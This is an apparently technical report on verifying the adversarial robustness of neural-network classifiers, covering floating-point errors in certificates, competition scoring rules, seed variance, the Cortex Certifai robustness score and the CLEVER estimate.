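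Numeric fields also depend on one another. Someone with debts of 12,000 dollars and an income of 40,000 has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.30. Claiming an income of 60,000 lowers the ratio to 0.20. A norm ball ignores this link, so it includes combinations that a lender would reject as inconsistent. For a loan model, a more useful perturbation set would change only the fields that applicants can misstate, keep each change within a plausible limit and preserve the links between fields. Niewzwaag and colleagues restricted their attack to plausible fields, but an attack doesn't certify robustness.

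### Exact proofs and rounded calculations

Most neural networks calculate in single precision, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of its steps. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, does not fix this order, and that software may choose a different algorithm on different hardware. Two machines can compute slightly different scores from the same file, and for an input near a class boundary they may return different classes.

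In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point error to obtain false certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened test images until MIPVerify could only just certify them, then searched within the certified radius for an image that the network classified differently, using five ways of running the same network. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The rate is presumably much lower for ordinary images, which are rarely so close to the limit of what MIPVerify will certify.

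A looser verifier leaves a wider margin to absorb rounding errors. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened versions. Jia and Rinard were still able to get a false certificate from CROWN by building a network for that purpose. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* also uses specially built networks whose actual robustness differs from the verifier's result. Verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 does not reliably fix this, because whoever builds the network can enlarge the effect of rounding.

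Rounding can also inflate the radius. For a linear classifier, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ is mathematically exact, but a computer may round it up. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found differently classified inputs within the computed radius in over 50% of attempts on random linear classifiers and up to 15% on a neural network. These figures include cases in which rounding also made the change to the input look smaller than it was. When the change was measured strictly, the rates were lower but not zero. Some of the violations appear only around the thirteenth decimal place, so they disprove the certificate but pose little practical danger. Interval arithmetic fixes the problem by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, with the lower end of the result used as the radius.

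Randomized smoothing can fail by a much wider margin. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that takes a single number x and returns class 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, where a = 210/255. In exact arithmetic, it always returns 1, but on a computer, the equality holds for practically all noisy copies of a and only 46% of noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, yet the smoothed classifier returns a different class at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

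The smoothing proof requires the noisy copies of two nearby inputs to overlap heavily. But rounding can leave patterns in the last digits of those copies that a classifier can use to identify the original input. Voráček and Hein used such patterns to build an image classifier that appeared to have 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although each image had an adversarial example within radius 1. A dishonest company could do the same if it knew an assessor's test images. Voráček and Hein also propose a sampling method for 8-bit images that restores the guarantee with almost no extra computation. On the ordinary networks they tested, it produced nearly the same certificates as the original method.

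Lipschitz certificates might be safer because they usually overestimate how fast the margin shrinks, and the surplus could absorb rounding errors. Murray tested this in 2026 on a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. For three normally trained image networks, false certificates appeared only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among 8-bit images found none.

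Murray then altered the weights of the digit network so that it adds a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In single precision, however, numbers near a million come in steps of 0.0625, so rounding errors can outweigh the small differences that decide the class. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. For similarly altered networks on clothing images and CIFAR-10, it refuted 204 and 370. A check based on exact arithmetic cannot detect the alteration, which matters whenever an assessor receives a network from someone who wants it to pass.

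Murray's solution is to require a larger margin. The margin must exceed the Lipschitz allowance plus a bound on the rounding errors anywhere within the radius. The bound is tighter if it also uses measurements from a run in double precision, with about 16 digits. The table gives the share of test inputs certified, whether or not the answer was right:

| Data | ℓ2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
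|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing images | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

The lost certificates may still be true, since the bound may overestimate the errors. Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to inputs that are large compared with the radius, not to the size of the network. The method rejected every certificate that the searches refuted. It certified nothing for networks running on 16-bit numbers, which save memory and computing time but round much more coarsely.

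According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, NNV and CORA all assume exact arithmetic. Checking the program code instead is still at an early stage. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) translates networks into plain C code and gives them to general software verifiers, half of which returned a significant number of wrong verdicts. Even a correct result for one program may not carry over to another machine. Murray cites a 2025 study of networks with hidden misbehaviour that appears only under a particular summation order or precision, so such a network could pass on an assessor's computer but fail on the company's.

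### The 2026 rule for checking counterexamples

Rounding also affects how VNN-COMP decides which tool is right when two disagree. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the claim or came within a small tolerance of doing so. Suppose the smallest margin in the perturbation set is 0.0000005 and the tolerance is 0.000001. One tool correctly proves that the margin stays positive. Another submits the input with the smallest margin, and the organisers accept it as a counterexample. The rules then count both results as correct, although they contradict each other. In the 2025 report, Kaulen and colleagues also considered an alternative scoring scheme, under which NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

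Under the 2026 rule, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, the submitted input must lie exactly within the original perturbation set. The organisers run it through the network with fixed software versions on a processor, not a graphics card, and there are three possible outcomes:

- If the output violates the claim exactly, the tool gets full points, and any tool that reported a proof gets a penalty.
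- If the output violates the claim only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result cannot count against another tool's proof.
- Otherwise, the result counts as incorrect.

This makes the verdict reproducible for the competition, but the verdict still depends on the software because the reference run also rounds. An input very close to the boundary may be a counterexample in one environment but not in another. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

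### Differences between training seeds

Two networks with the same design and training data can differ because training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much the seed affects certification. They trained ten small image networks on handwritten digits and another ten to detect frost in pictures of Mars, changing only the seed within each group. Training stopped once accuracy reached 99.4% on the digits or 84% on the Mars pictures.

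They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. They also split the images into two halves and calculated whether networks that did well on one half did well on the other:

| Data | ℓ∞ radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
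| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.057 points for the digit networks and 0.198 for the Mars networks. An accuracy test would therefore not show that a retrained network had certificates for far fewer images than its predecessor. At radius 0.007, the share of images with certificates is 83% for a digit network one standard deviation above the mean and 25% for a network one standard deviation below it.

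These differences look less extreme when expressed as distances. The mean certified share falls from 81.6% to 22.3% as the radius grows from 0.006 to 0.008, so a network with radii only 15% larger than average could certify about 80% at 0.007 instead of 54%. Some of the variation may also reflect how easily α,β-CROWN can verify each network within five minutes rather than how robust the network is.

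Le and Cao compare their results with eleven papers on certified robustness, whose largest reported improvement is 9.85 percentage points. They conclude that many published gains could be due to chance. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because they trained their own networks in the ordinary way, while those papers mostly propose methods for making networks more certifiable. Such networks may vary less between seeds, but Le and Cao did not test this. The low correlations on Mars pictures are hard to interpret, since each half contains only 50 images and random variation could obscure real differences between networks.

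Even if certified training turns out to be more stable, an auditor's certificates apply to only one set of weights. If a lender retrains its credit model the following month, the auditor has to repeat the certification, even if the design, data and accuracy stay the same. To assess the training procedure as a whole, the auditor would need results from several seeds. A company that trains ten models and picks the one with the most certificates should also test that model on fresh inputs, because its lead may be partly luck.

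### From test inputs to new inputs

Every certificate belongs to a single input, so the certified accuracy of 62.69% on HIGGS proves nothing about the next case. If new cases come independently from the same source, though, statistics gives an estimate. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured share and n the number of test inputs. For the 500,000 test cases of HIGGS, this gives 0.13 percentage points either way. With only 100 test cases, it would be about 9.5 points.

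An estimate of certified accuracy no longer holds if the source of the inputs changes. Suppose a credit model has a certified accuracy of 70% for existing kinds of customers and 20% for people with short credit histories, who make up a tenth of applicants. The overall figure is 65%. If the lender starts advertising to the second group and its share rises to half, the figure drops to 45%, although the model and its original certificates are unchanged. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the inputs a network will receive in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition. Verification therefore usually covers small regions around known examples.

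A company can run the certifier on each new input instead of relying on the average, which is practical for Lipschitz networks. Cullen and colleagues describe a version of these networks that abstains whenever an input lies too close to a class boundary. Any two inputs within the chosen distance of each other then get the same class, unless the network abstains on at least one of them. This holds for all inputs, including ones from a new source. The proof does not limit how often the network abstains or show that its answers are right.

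Attackers choose their inputs rather than drawing them at random. An applicant who can prepare several versions of an application, or a fraudster with many stolen identities, can look for a starting point where the model has no certificate or gives a certified wrong answer. At a certified accuracy of 65%, the other 35% of test inputs fall into one of these two groups.

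## How Cortex Certifai computes its robustness score

Cortex Certifai needs only black-box access to a model. It searches for altered versions of each input that change the model's answer. Its robustness score is based on the average distance between the inputs and the closest such versions it finds.

The method originated at the University of Texas at Austin and CognitiveScale, an Austin software company. *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) described a first version, and the same researchers presented a revised one in 2020 under the same title. Later that year, Henderson, Sharma and colleagues introduced the commercial toolkit in *Certifai*. They describe it as an improvement on the published algorithm, so the product may differ in detail from the research papers. The Finnish company Tecnotree bought CognitiveScale's intellectual property, including Certifai, in December 2022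 (Tecnotree, 2022).

### The genetic search

A counterfactual, as CognitiveScale uses the word, is a generated input close to a real one that receives a different prediction. If F(x) is the class of input x and d measures distance, the ideal counterfactual c solves this problem:

minimise d(x, c) subject to F(c) ≠ F(x)

The smallest possible value of d(x, c) is the minimum distortion r*(x), with d in place of a norm. Attacks such as DeepFool tackle the same problem, but they use the network's weights to calculate which way to move. Certifai sees only the model's answers, so it uses a genetic algorithm, a trial-and-error search modelled on natural selection. Sharma and colleagues give these steps:

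1. Draw random points from the permitted range of values and keep those whose class differs from that of x.
2. Give each point a fitness of 1/d(x, c), so that closer points rank higher, and select the fittest.
3. Mutate some of the selected points by changing some of their values at random. The mutation probability is 0.2.
4. Cross over some of the points by swapping values between them. The crossover probability is 0.5.
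5. Send the new points to the model, discard any that get the same class as x, and compute the fitness of the rest.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of generations, then return the fittest point.

If the model has more than two classes, the user can also require the counterfactual to belong to a particular one.

Take the two-unit network f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (1, 0.5), where f = 0.5 and the class is A. Let both inputs range from 0 to 2, and let d be the plain ℓ1 distance. The network returns class B wherever x₂ is at most a third of x₁, which is one sixth of the square, so about one random point in six survives step 1. Suppose these are three of the survivors:

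| Point | f | ℓ1 distance | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.6, 0.4) | −0.4 | 0.7 | 1.43 |
| (1.3, 0.3) | −0.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| (1.0, 0.1) | −0.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

Swapping the x₂ values of (1.3, 0.3) and (1.0, 0.1) gives (1.0, 0.3) as one of the new points. There f = −0.1, so the class is still B, and the distance is 0.20. Swapping the x₂ values of (1.6, 0.4) and (1.0, 0.1) gives (1.0, 0.4), at a distance of 0.10. But f = 0.2 there, so the class is A and the search discards the point.

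Finding a point better than (1.0, 0.3) is now much harder. The class B points closer than 0.20 form a small triangle, and only one random point in 3,200 lands in it. Mutation is more likely to succeed, because if a point already has x₁ = 1, its new x₂ only has to fall between 0.300 and 0.333, which is 1/60 of the range.

The population is the number of points that the search keeps in play. Sharma and colleagues give a rule for it, the square of the number of features (input fields or pixels) with a cap of 30,000. The rule would allow only four points for the two-unit network. In their 2019 experiments, they used larger populations than this for the smaller data sets:

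| Data | Features | Population by the rule | Population used | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 8 | 64 | 500 | 300 |
| Census income records | 14 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |

If every generation sends a full population to the model, one diabetes record takes 150,000 queries and one digit takes 30 million. For comparison, randomized smoothing typically runs the model 100,000 times to certify an image. The product's default population is 4,000, regardless of the number of features. CognitiveScale's *Configuration Files* recommends at least that many for production use and describes 500 as enough for testing.

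### Why the reported distance is an upper bound

If the search stops at (1.0, 0.3), it reports a distance of 0.20. The true ℓ1 minimum is 0.167, at (1, 0.333), so the reported distance is 20% too high. It is still an upper bound on the minimum distortion, as is the distance of any successful attack.

CognitiveScale's *Certifai Algorithm Primer* guarantees that each counterfactual gets a different class, but says that with limited computing time "it is not possible to guarantee" that it is the closest one. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge this, and argue that any practical method for arbitrary black-box models has the same limitation. They are right that black-box access rules out a proof, because after any finite number of queries, a closer counterfactual may exist at an untested point. A tester who has the weights can use CROWN, which for this network gives the lower bound f ≥ 0.5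 − 3ε in ℓ1 and so certifies the full radius of 0.167.

A short reported distance therefore proves that the model is fragile at that input, but a long one may only mean that the search missed a closer input that changes the prediction. This can distort comparisons between models. Suppose model A has a minimum distortion of 0.30 and the search returns 0.33, while model B has a minimum distortion of 0.25 and the search returns 0.40. Model B then gets the better result even though it is more fragile. This could happen if B's class boundary is so irregular that the search misses the closest points across it.

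A tester can often shorten a reported distance with little computation by testing points on the straight line between the input and its counterfactual. Ten rounds of bisection between (1, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.3) reduce the distance from 0.20 to within 0.0002 of the true minimum. But the result depends on the direction of the line. Starting from (1.3, 0.3), the same procedure stops at about 0.28.

### Distances for tables and images

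Certifai has to add up changes in fields with different units, such as dollars and years, so for numeric fields Sharma and colleagues divide each change by the field's median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the field's values from their median. They call the sum of these scaled changes NormAbs. If the MAD of income is $12,000, a raise of $6,000 counts as 0.5. A few extreme values, such as the highest incomes in the Lending Club data, hardly affect the MAD.

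For categorical fields they use a simple matching distance, SimpMat, which depends on how many categories differ. The 2020 paper adds the two parts:

d(x, c) = NormAbs(x, c) + SimpMat(x, c)

The 2019 paper weights each part by the share of fields of that type. If s is the share of numeric fields, the distance is

d(x, c) = s · NormAbs(x, c) + (1 − s) · SimpMat(x, c)

The choice of formula can determine which counterfactual is closest. Suppose a loan application has three numeric fields and one categorical field, and a changed category counts as 1. Two changes would each get the loan approved:

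| Change | Distance, 2020 formula | Distance, 2019 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 0.5 MAD and change home ownership | 1.5 | 0.625 |
| Raise income by 1.3 MAD | 1.3 | 0.975 |

Raising income alone is the closer counterfactual under the 2020 formula, but the combined change is closer under the 2019 formula. CognitiveScale's patent application *Robustness Score for an Opaque Model* (Ghosh, Henderson and Sanchez, 2020) uses the 2019 weights.

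According to CognitiveScale, Cortex Certifai combines the ℓ1 distance with a sparsity prior, which favors counterfactuals that change few fields. This makes explanations shorter, but the search may pass over a closer counterfactual that changes several fields slightly.

Certifai calls the unit for each field the field's spread. CognitiveScale's glossary defines the spread of a numeric field as its MAD. If more than half the values are identical, the MAD is zero and Certifai uses the standard deviation instead. The spread of a categorical field is 1. Users can also set the spread of a numeric field themselves, according to CognitiveScale's *Scan Definition Reference*. Halving it doubles the measured size of every change to that field, so two scans of the same model and data can produce different distances.

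For images, Sharma and colleagues use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is meant to reflect how similar two pictures look to a person. It runs from 0 for very different images to 1 for identical ones, and the distance is

d(x, c) = 1 / SSIM(x, c)

Two identical images therefore have a distance of 1 rather than 0, and an SSIM of 0.5 gives a distance of 2. Such distances are not directly comparable with a certified radius in ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

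### Restricting the search

Users can restrict which counterfactuals the search generates. In the research version, they can keep a field fixed, limit a numeric field to a range, or limit a categorical field to certain values. They can also request several counterfactuals per input, though the robustness score uses only one. If the restrictions are too tight for the search to find any counterfactuals, the program prompts the user to loosen them.

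The diabetes experiments of Sharma and colleagues show why such limits matter. For one patient at high predicted risk, the unrestricted search lowered the body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which the researchers call infeasible. With limits on each field, the search instead lowered the glucose level from 115 to 71. For another patient, the unrestricted search raised the age from 34 to 44.

A feature restriction shrinks the perturbation set, so the distance to the nearest counterfactual can grow but can't shrink. In the two-unit network, fixing x₂ increases that distance from 0.167 to 0.5. CognitiveScale applies its feature restrictions to explanations, the explainability score and one of its fairness measures, but does not list robustness among their uses. The robustness search can presumably change an applicant's age, for instance, so its distances may be shorter than any change a real applicant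 could make.

The robustness search also depends on the minimum and maximum of each numeric field. Certifai infers these from the data unless the user sets them, and a narrower range can raise the average distance even when the model stays the same.

The product also scans models that predict a number, such as the cost of an insurance claim. These have no classes, so the user decides how large a change in the prediction counts as a different answer. The default is half a standard deviation of the model's predictions. The user can also set a fixed cut-off, such as a credit score of 650. Requiring a larger change makes counterfactuals harder to reach and so tends to raise the robustness score.

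### CERScore and the effect of averaging

Sharma and colleagues define the robustness of a whole model as the average distance between inputs and their counterfactuals:

CERScore(model) = E[d(x, c*)]

E stands for the average over inputs. The papers use c* for both the closest possible counterfactual and the best one the search finds. CERScore would be the average minimum distortion if it were calculated from the closest counterfactuals, but when calculated from the ones the search finds, it is an upper bound on that average for the tested inputs.

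An average can also hide fragile inputs. If a model has a distance of 1.0 for nine inputs and 0.01 for a tenth, its average is 0.90. A second model with a distance of 0.85 for all ten inputs gets a lower score, even though its most fragile input is 85 times as far from a changed prediction. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 could distinguish the two models, because it would be at most 90% for the first and could reach 100% for the second.

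CognitiveScale's *Interpret Scan Results* describes a real case of such a weak spot. A decision tree predicted no diabetes for a patient with a glucose level of 155, but predicted diabetes at a level of 154 with everything else unchanged. CognitiveScale calls this behaviour questionable, because higher glucose usually makes diabetes more likely, and attributes it to overfitting. A user would see this case in the list of explanations, but could not detect it from the average distance alone.

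The patent application gives the mean only as an example of a statistic for summarising the distances. The minimum or a low percentile would show more about the most fragile inputs. A user can calculate either by turning on an option, off by default, that saves the counterfactuals to a file, but a customer who receives only the score can't calculate them.

The product may not test every row of the data either. By default, a scan can stop once it has tested 100 rows and its estimate of the average distance is within 10% of the true value at 95% confidence. The scan needs about 100 rows if the standard deviation of the distances is half their mean, and almost 400 if the two are equal. If one row in 1,000 has a distance near zero, a random sample of 100 rows would contain no such row about 90% of the time. The 10% margin covers only sampling error in the average, not error from closer counterfactuals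 that the search missed.

### Normalising by the spread within classes

A CERScore of 0.9 may be large for one data set and small for another. To make scores comparable, Sharma and colleagues divide by the average distance between two data points of the same class:

NCERScore = CERScore / Σₖ P(class k) · E[distance between two points in class k]

Suppose 70% of a lender's cases are in the class "will repay" and are 4 apart on average, and the other 30% are in "will default" and are 6 apart on average. The denominator is 0.7 · 4 + 0.3 · 6 = 4.6, so a CERScore of 0.92 becomes an NCERScore of 0.92 / 4.6 = 0.20. The NCERScore can exceed 1 if each class is a tight cluster far from the class boundary.

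The denominator also includes fields that the model doesn't use. If the lender adds such a field and it increases the average distance within both classes by 1.4, the denominator rises to 6.0. The distance to the nearest counterfactual stays the same under the 2020 formula, because changing an unused field never changes the model's answer. The NCERScore therefore falls from 0.20 to 0.15, although the model gives every applicant the same answer as before.

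CognitiveScale's *Interpret Scan Results for Data Scientists* notes that the product's robustness score needs no true labels, so the classes in the product's version of the denominator are presumably those the model predicts. If so, two models tested on the same data can have different denominators, and the one with the larger average distance may not get the higher score.

### The scale from 0 to 100

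The product usually reports robustness on a scale from 0 to 100. CognitiveScale says that it first normalises the distance by the spread within classes and then applies "a proprietary non-linear but monotonic function". Monotonic means that a larger normalised distance never gets a lower score. Because the function is secret, outsiders can't convert a score back into a distance. Here are two functions that would fit the description, though neither is known to be the one in Certifai:

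| Score | Distance if the score is 100 · (1 − e^(−d)) | Distance if the score is 100 · d/(1 + d) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 2.3 | 9.0 |

The two functions give nearly the same distance at a score of 10, but at 90 the distances differ by a factor of almost four. An outsider also can't tell whether raising the score from 80 to 90 requires a larger increase in distance than raising it from 20 to 30.

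For a tutorial, CognitiveScale trained several small neural networks on data with two features, varying a setting that smooths the boundary between the classes. The robustness score was below 0.15 for settings up to 0.1 but 21.09 at a setting of 1. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the average distance grew more than 140-fold or the scaling function compresses short distances.

The order of averaging and scaling also matters, because scaling each distance first could reverse a ranking. CognitiveScale's *Robustness* describes the distances as "averaged and normalized", which suggests that the scaling comes after the averaging. Suppose one model has normalised distances of 0.5 and 0.5, and a second has 0.05 and 1.1. The second model has the higher average, 0.575 against 0.5. But applying 100 · (1 − e^(−d)) to each distance before averaging gives the second model a score of 36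 and the first a score of 39.

Outsiders can check part of the calculation. *certifai*, an independent open-source program by Ighina, implements the research method and computes the average distance with or without normalisation. Anyone with suitable data and query access to the model can therefore estimate its NCERScore, though results will vary somewhat because the search is random. Checking the commercial score requires the product itself. According to CognitiveScale's *Changelog*, the company removed the toolkit from its website with version 1.3.16 and told users to contact a representative instead. The changelog also lists "algorithm fixes and optimizations" in a version from July 2020, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

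### What black-box access makes possible

The design that rules out a proof also lets Certifai test almost any model that takes tabular data. A user supplies a data set and a way to query the model, for example over a web connection. The model can be written in any programming language, and it can be a decision tree or a hand-written set of rules. The outputs of trees and rule sets jump at fixed thresholds and stay constant in between, so they have no slope for an attack like DeepFool to follow, but a genetic search doesn't need one. A supplier can also have its model tested without disclosing the weights, which Sharma and colleagues give as a reason for black-box testing.

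Computing the score doesn't require true labels, so a lender can score the model on this month's applications without waiting years to see who repays. CognitiveScale recommends recording the score when the lender chooses a model and checking later whether it has drifted. The lender needs a live connection to the model, not just a file of past predictions, because the search must query inputs that no applicant has submitted.

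The search also produces usable explanations. For one person in the census data whom the model placed in the lower income group, Sharma and colleagues found two separate ways to change the prediction. The person could have a bachelor's degree and a managerial job, or could work 70 hours a week instead of 50 and move from local government to the private sector. Both describe only how the model responds, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim that either change would raise the person's income.

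Google's What-If Tool also offers counterfactuals, but it picks them from the existing data. The nearest record with a different prediction may be far from the input, and showing it may reveal another person's details. Certifai avoids this privacy risk by generating new points, which CognitiveScale says are generally much closer to the input.

The research method also works on images. In the 2019 experiments, the search changed the predictions of a digit classifier with 99.46% accuracy by altering images so slightly that they looked almost unchanged. However, the toolkit that Henderson and colleagues introduced in 2020 accepted only tabular data, and CognitiveScale's *What is Certifai?*, written for version 1.3.16, still describes a product for tabular data. One reason may be that the search could take up to 30 million queries for a single digit image.

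## Whether the score tracks robustness

Certifai's distances are upper bounds on the minimum distortion, but a score computed from them could still rank models correctly if the search overestimated every model's minimum by about the same factor. In 2019, Sharma and colleagues tested their ranking against CLEVER, which estimates robustness using the gradients (slopes) of a network's scores. No published experiment appears to have compared Certifai's scores with exact minimum distortions.

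### The ImageNet test

Sharma and colleagues took three networks trained on ImageNet and drew 50 random images from each of 100 classes. For each of the 5,000 images, they searched for a counterfactual in the class to which the network assigned the second-highest probability, with 1/SSIM as the distance. They also computed CLEVER scores for the same images.

The last column of the table comes from a separate test on 100 ImageNet images by Weng and colleagues, who developed CLEVER. It gives the average ℓ2 size of the changes that the CW attack, a strong gradient-based method, used to make the classifier choose the class it had ranked second most likely.

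| Network | CERScore | 95% interval | CLEVER | CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.17 | 1.09–1.25 | 0.229 | 0.287 |
| MobileNet | 1.08 | 1.06–1.09 | 0.151 | 0.190 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 | 1.05–1.08 | 0.137 | 0.212 |

CERScore and CLEVER rank the networks in the same order, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that CERScore can evaluate robustness without access to a model's weights. The agreement is weak evidence because three networks have only six possible orders, so two unrelated scores would agree one time in six. The intervals for MobileNet and ResNet-50 also overlap. Their scores differ by 0.02, or roughly 1.8 standard errors, which is slightly below the usual threshold of 1.96, and the CW attack ranks these two networks in the opposite order.

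Even the top ranking depends on the target class. When Weng and colleagues ran the CW attack towards a random class instead, Inception-v3 was the network that could be fooled with the smallest changes of the three. CLEVER itself ranked MobileNet first when the target was the least likely class.

The scores are hard to read because an unchanged image already has a distance of 1. The networks differ only in the excess over 1, which is 0.17, 0.08 and 0.06. Sharma and colleagues interpret the score of 1.17 as an average SSIM of 1/1.17 = 0.85, but inverting the average distance does not generally give the average SSIM. For example, two counterfactuals with SSIMs of 1 and 0.5 have distances of 1 and 2, which average 1.5. The inverse of 1.5 is 0.67, while the average SSIM is 0.75.

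The wide interval for Inception-v3 suggests that a few images could account for the network's entire lead. If Sharma and colleagues computed the interval in the usual way from all 5,000 distances, the distances had a standard deviation of about 2.9. Since no distance can be below 1 and the average is only 1.17, a spread that large requires at least one distance of about 50. A counterfactual at that distance has an SSIM of 0.02, so it hardly resembles the original. The figures would fit, for example, 17 images at a distance of 50 and 4,983 at a distance of 1. The average SSIM would then be 0.997, and the entire lead would come from those 17 images.

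The real distances were probably less extreme than in this example. But the CW attack succeeded on every image that Weng and colleagues tested, with small changes on average, so a distance of 50 is more likely to mean that the genetic search failed than that the network was robust. With the digit experiment's settings, the search would have taken 150 billion queries per network, so Sharma and colleagues presumably ran a much shorter one.

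### Small data sets and the two-moons tutorial

Sharma and colleagues also trained three kinds of model on three small data sets: a decision tree, a neural network and a support vector machine (SVM), which in this case draws a smooth, curved boundary between classes. The table gives each model's NCERScore, with its test accuracy in brackets:

| Model | Iris flowers (150 cases, 4 features) | Diabetes (768 cases, 8 features) | Breast cancer (569 cases, 32 features) |
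|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.132 (95.67%) | 0.074 (73.25%) | 0.081 (95.80%) |
| SVM | 0.235 (95.67%) | 0.387 (81.42%) | 0.121 (96.50%) |
| Neural network | 0.241 (95.67%) | 0.486 (98.61%) | 0.124 (96.50%) |

The iris result is the most informative, because all three models have the same accuracy but the tree's score is little more than half the others'. Sharma and colleagues plotted the class boundaries for two of the four features and found that the flowers lay closer on average to the tree's boundaries. This agrees with the score, although distances measured in two features may not hold in all four. On the diabetes data, the score and accuracy rise together, so the result does not show that the score measures anything beyond accuracy.

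Sharma and colleagues call the neural network the most robust model on all three data sets. Its lead over the SVM is only 0.003 on breast cancer and 0.006 on iris, and they report no intervals for these figures, although the search is random.

The search could also account for part of the gap between the tree and the other two models. A tree's boundary consists of thresholds on single fields, which a search can cross by changing one value. Crossing a slanted boundary at its nearest point usually requires several coordinated changes, so the search may overestimate that distance by more than it does for the tree. The experiment can't separate this effect from a real difference in robustness.

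CognitiveScale's two-moons tutorial plots a network's decision boundary on data that form two interlocking crescents. With little smoothing, the boundary follows individual training points closely and the score is below 0.15. With more smoothing, the boundary is much simpler and the score rises to 21.09, so the score moves in the expected direction. But a search can cover a two-feature space thoroughly, so this result is little evidence that the score tracks robustness in a loan model with fifty features.

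CognitiveScale does not recommend a threshold for a good score, and it advises data scientists to choose a model by measures that use true labels. Sharma and colleagues, however, write that a developer can use the NCERScore to choose the most robust model. The score can be less accurate for monitoring a chosen model for drift than for ranking models, because the model stays the same and the search error probably stays similar from month to month.

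### How CLEVER estimates a lower bound

CLEVER uses the same formula as a Lipschitz certificate, the margin divided by the steepest slope, but it estimates the steepest slope near the input from random samples. For a given rival class, Weng and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the input. At each point, use the network's weights to compute how steeply the gap between the two class scores changes.
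2. Keep the steepest slope. Repeat the first step to collect 500 such maxima.
3. Fit a curve called the reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, and take its upper limit as the steepest slope in the region.
4. Divide the gap at the original input by this slope. If the result exceeds 5, return 5.

Step 3 relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in random samples. If the maxima of larger and larger samples settle into a stable distribution, that distribution must be one of three types, and only the reverse Weibull has an upper limit. The fitted limit can be higher than the largest slope in the sample, which is its advantage over using that slope as the estimate.

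In Weng and colleagues' experiments, a statistical test rejected the fitted curve for fewer than 7% of inputs on every network. However, a curve can fit the sampled maxima well and still have the wrong upper limit if the steepest slopes occur in a region so small that no sample lands there.

The CLEVER score is therefore an estimate of a lower bound, with no guarantee. On Inception-v3, it exceeded the distance of a successful CW attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. It was not a lower bound for those images, though Weng and colleagues describe the excess as fairly small. On the other two networks, this happened for at most 4% of images. CLEVER was thus least reliable for Inception-v3, and its main agreement with CERScore is that both rank that network first.

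The method is also slow. One round of 1,024 samples took 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3 on a single graphics card, so 500 rounds would take 74 minutes for one image and one target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 rounds usually gave a similar score.

### Gradient masking and the dispute over CLEVER

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as a condition in which a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples. The examples still exist, but attacks that follow the gradients do not reach them. Goodfellow (2018) argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that CLEVER has the same weakness as these attacks.

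His example starts with an ordinary, fragile network and adds a step that rounds every input to one of 255 levels per unit. The network's output is then flat between jumps, so the slope at a random point is almost certainly zero. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score, even though rounding has barely changed its answers.

CLEVER's theory excludes a true staircase function, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a very steep ramp, whose Lipschitz constant is finite. If the ramps cover a billionth of the range of a single input, there is about a 0.05% chance that any of the 512,000 samples CLEVER draws will land on a ramp.

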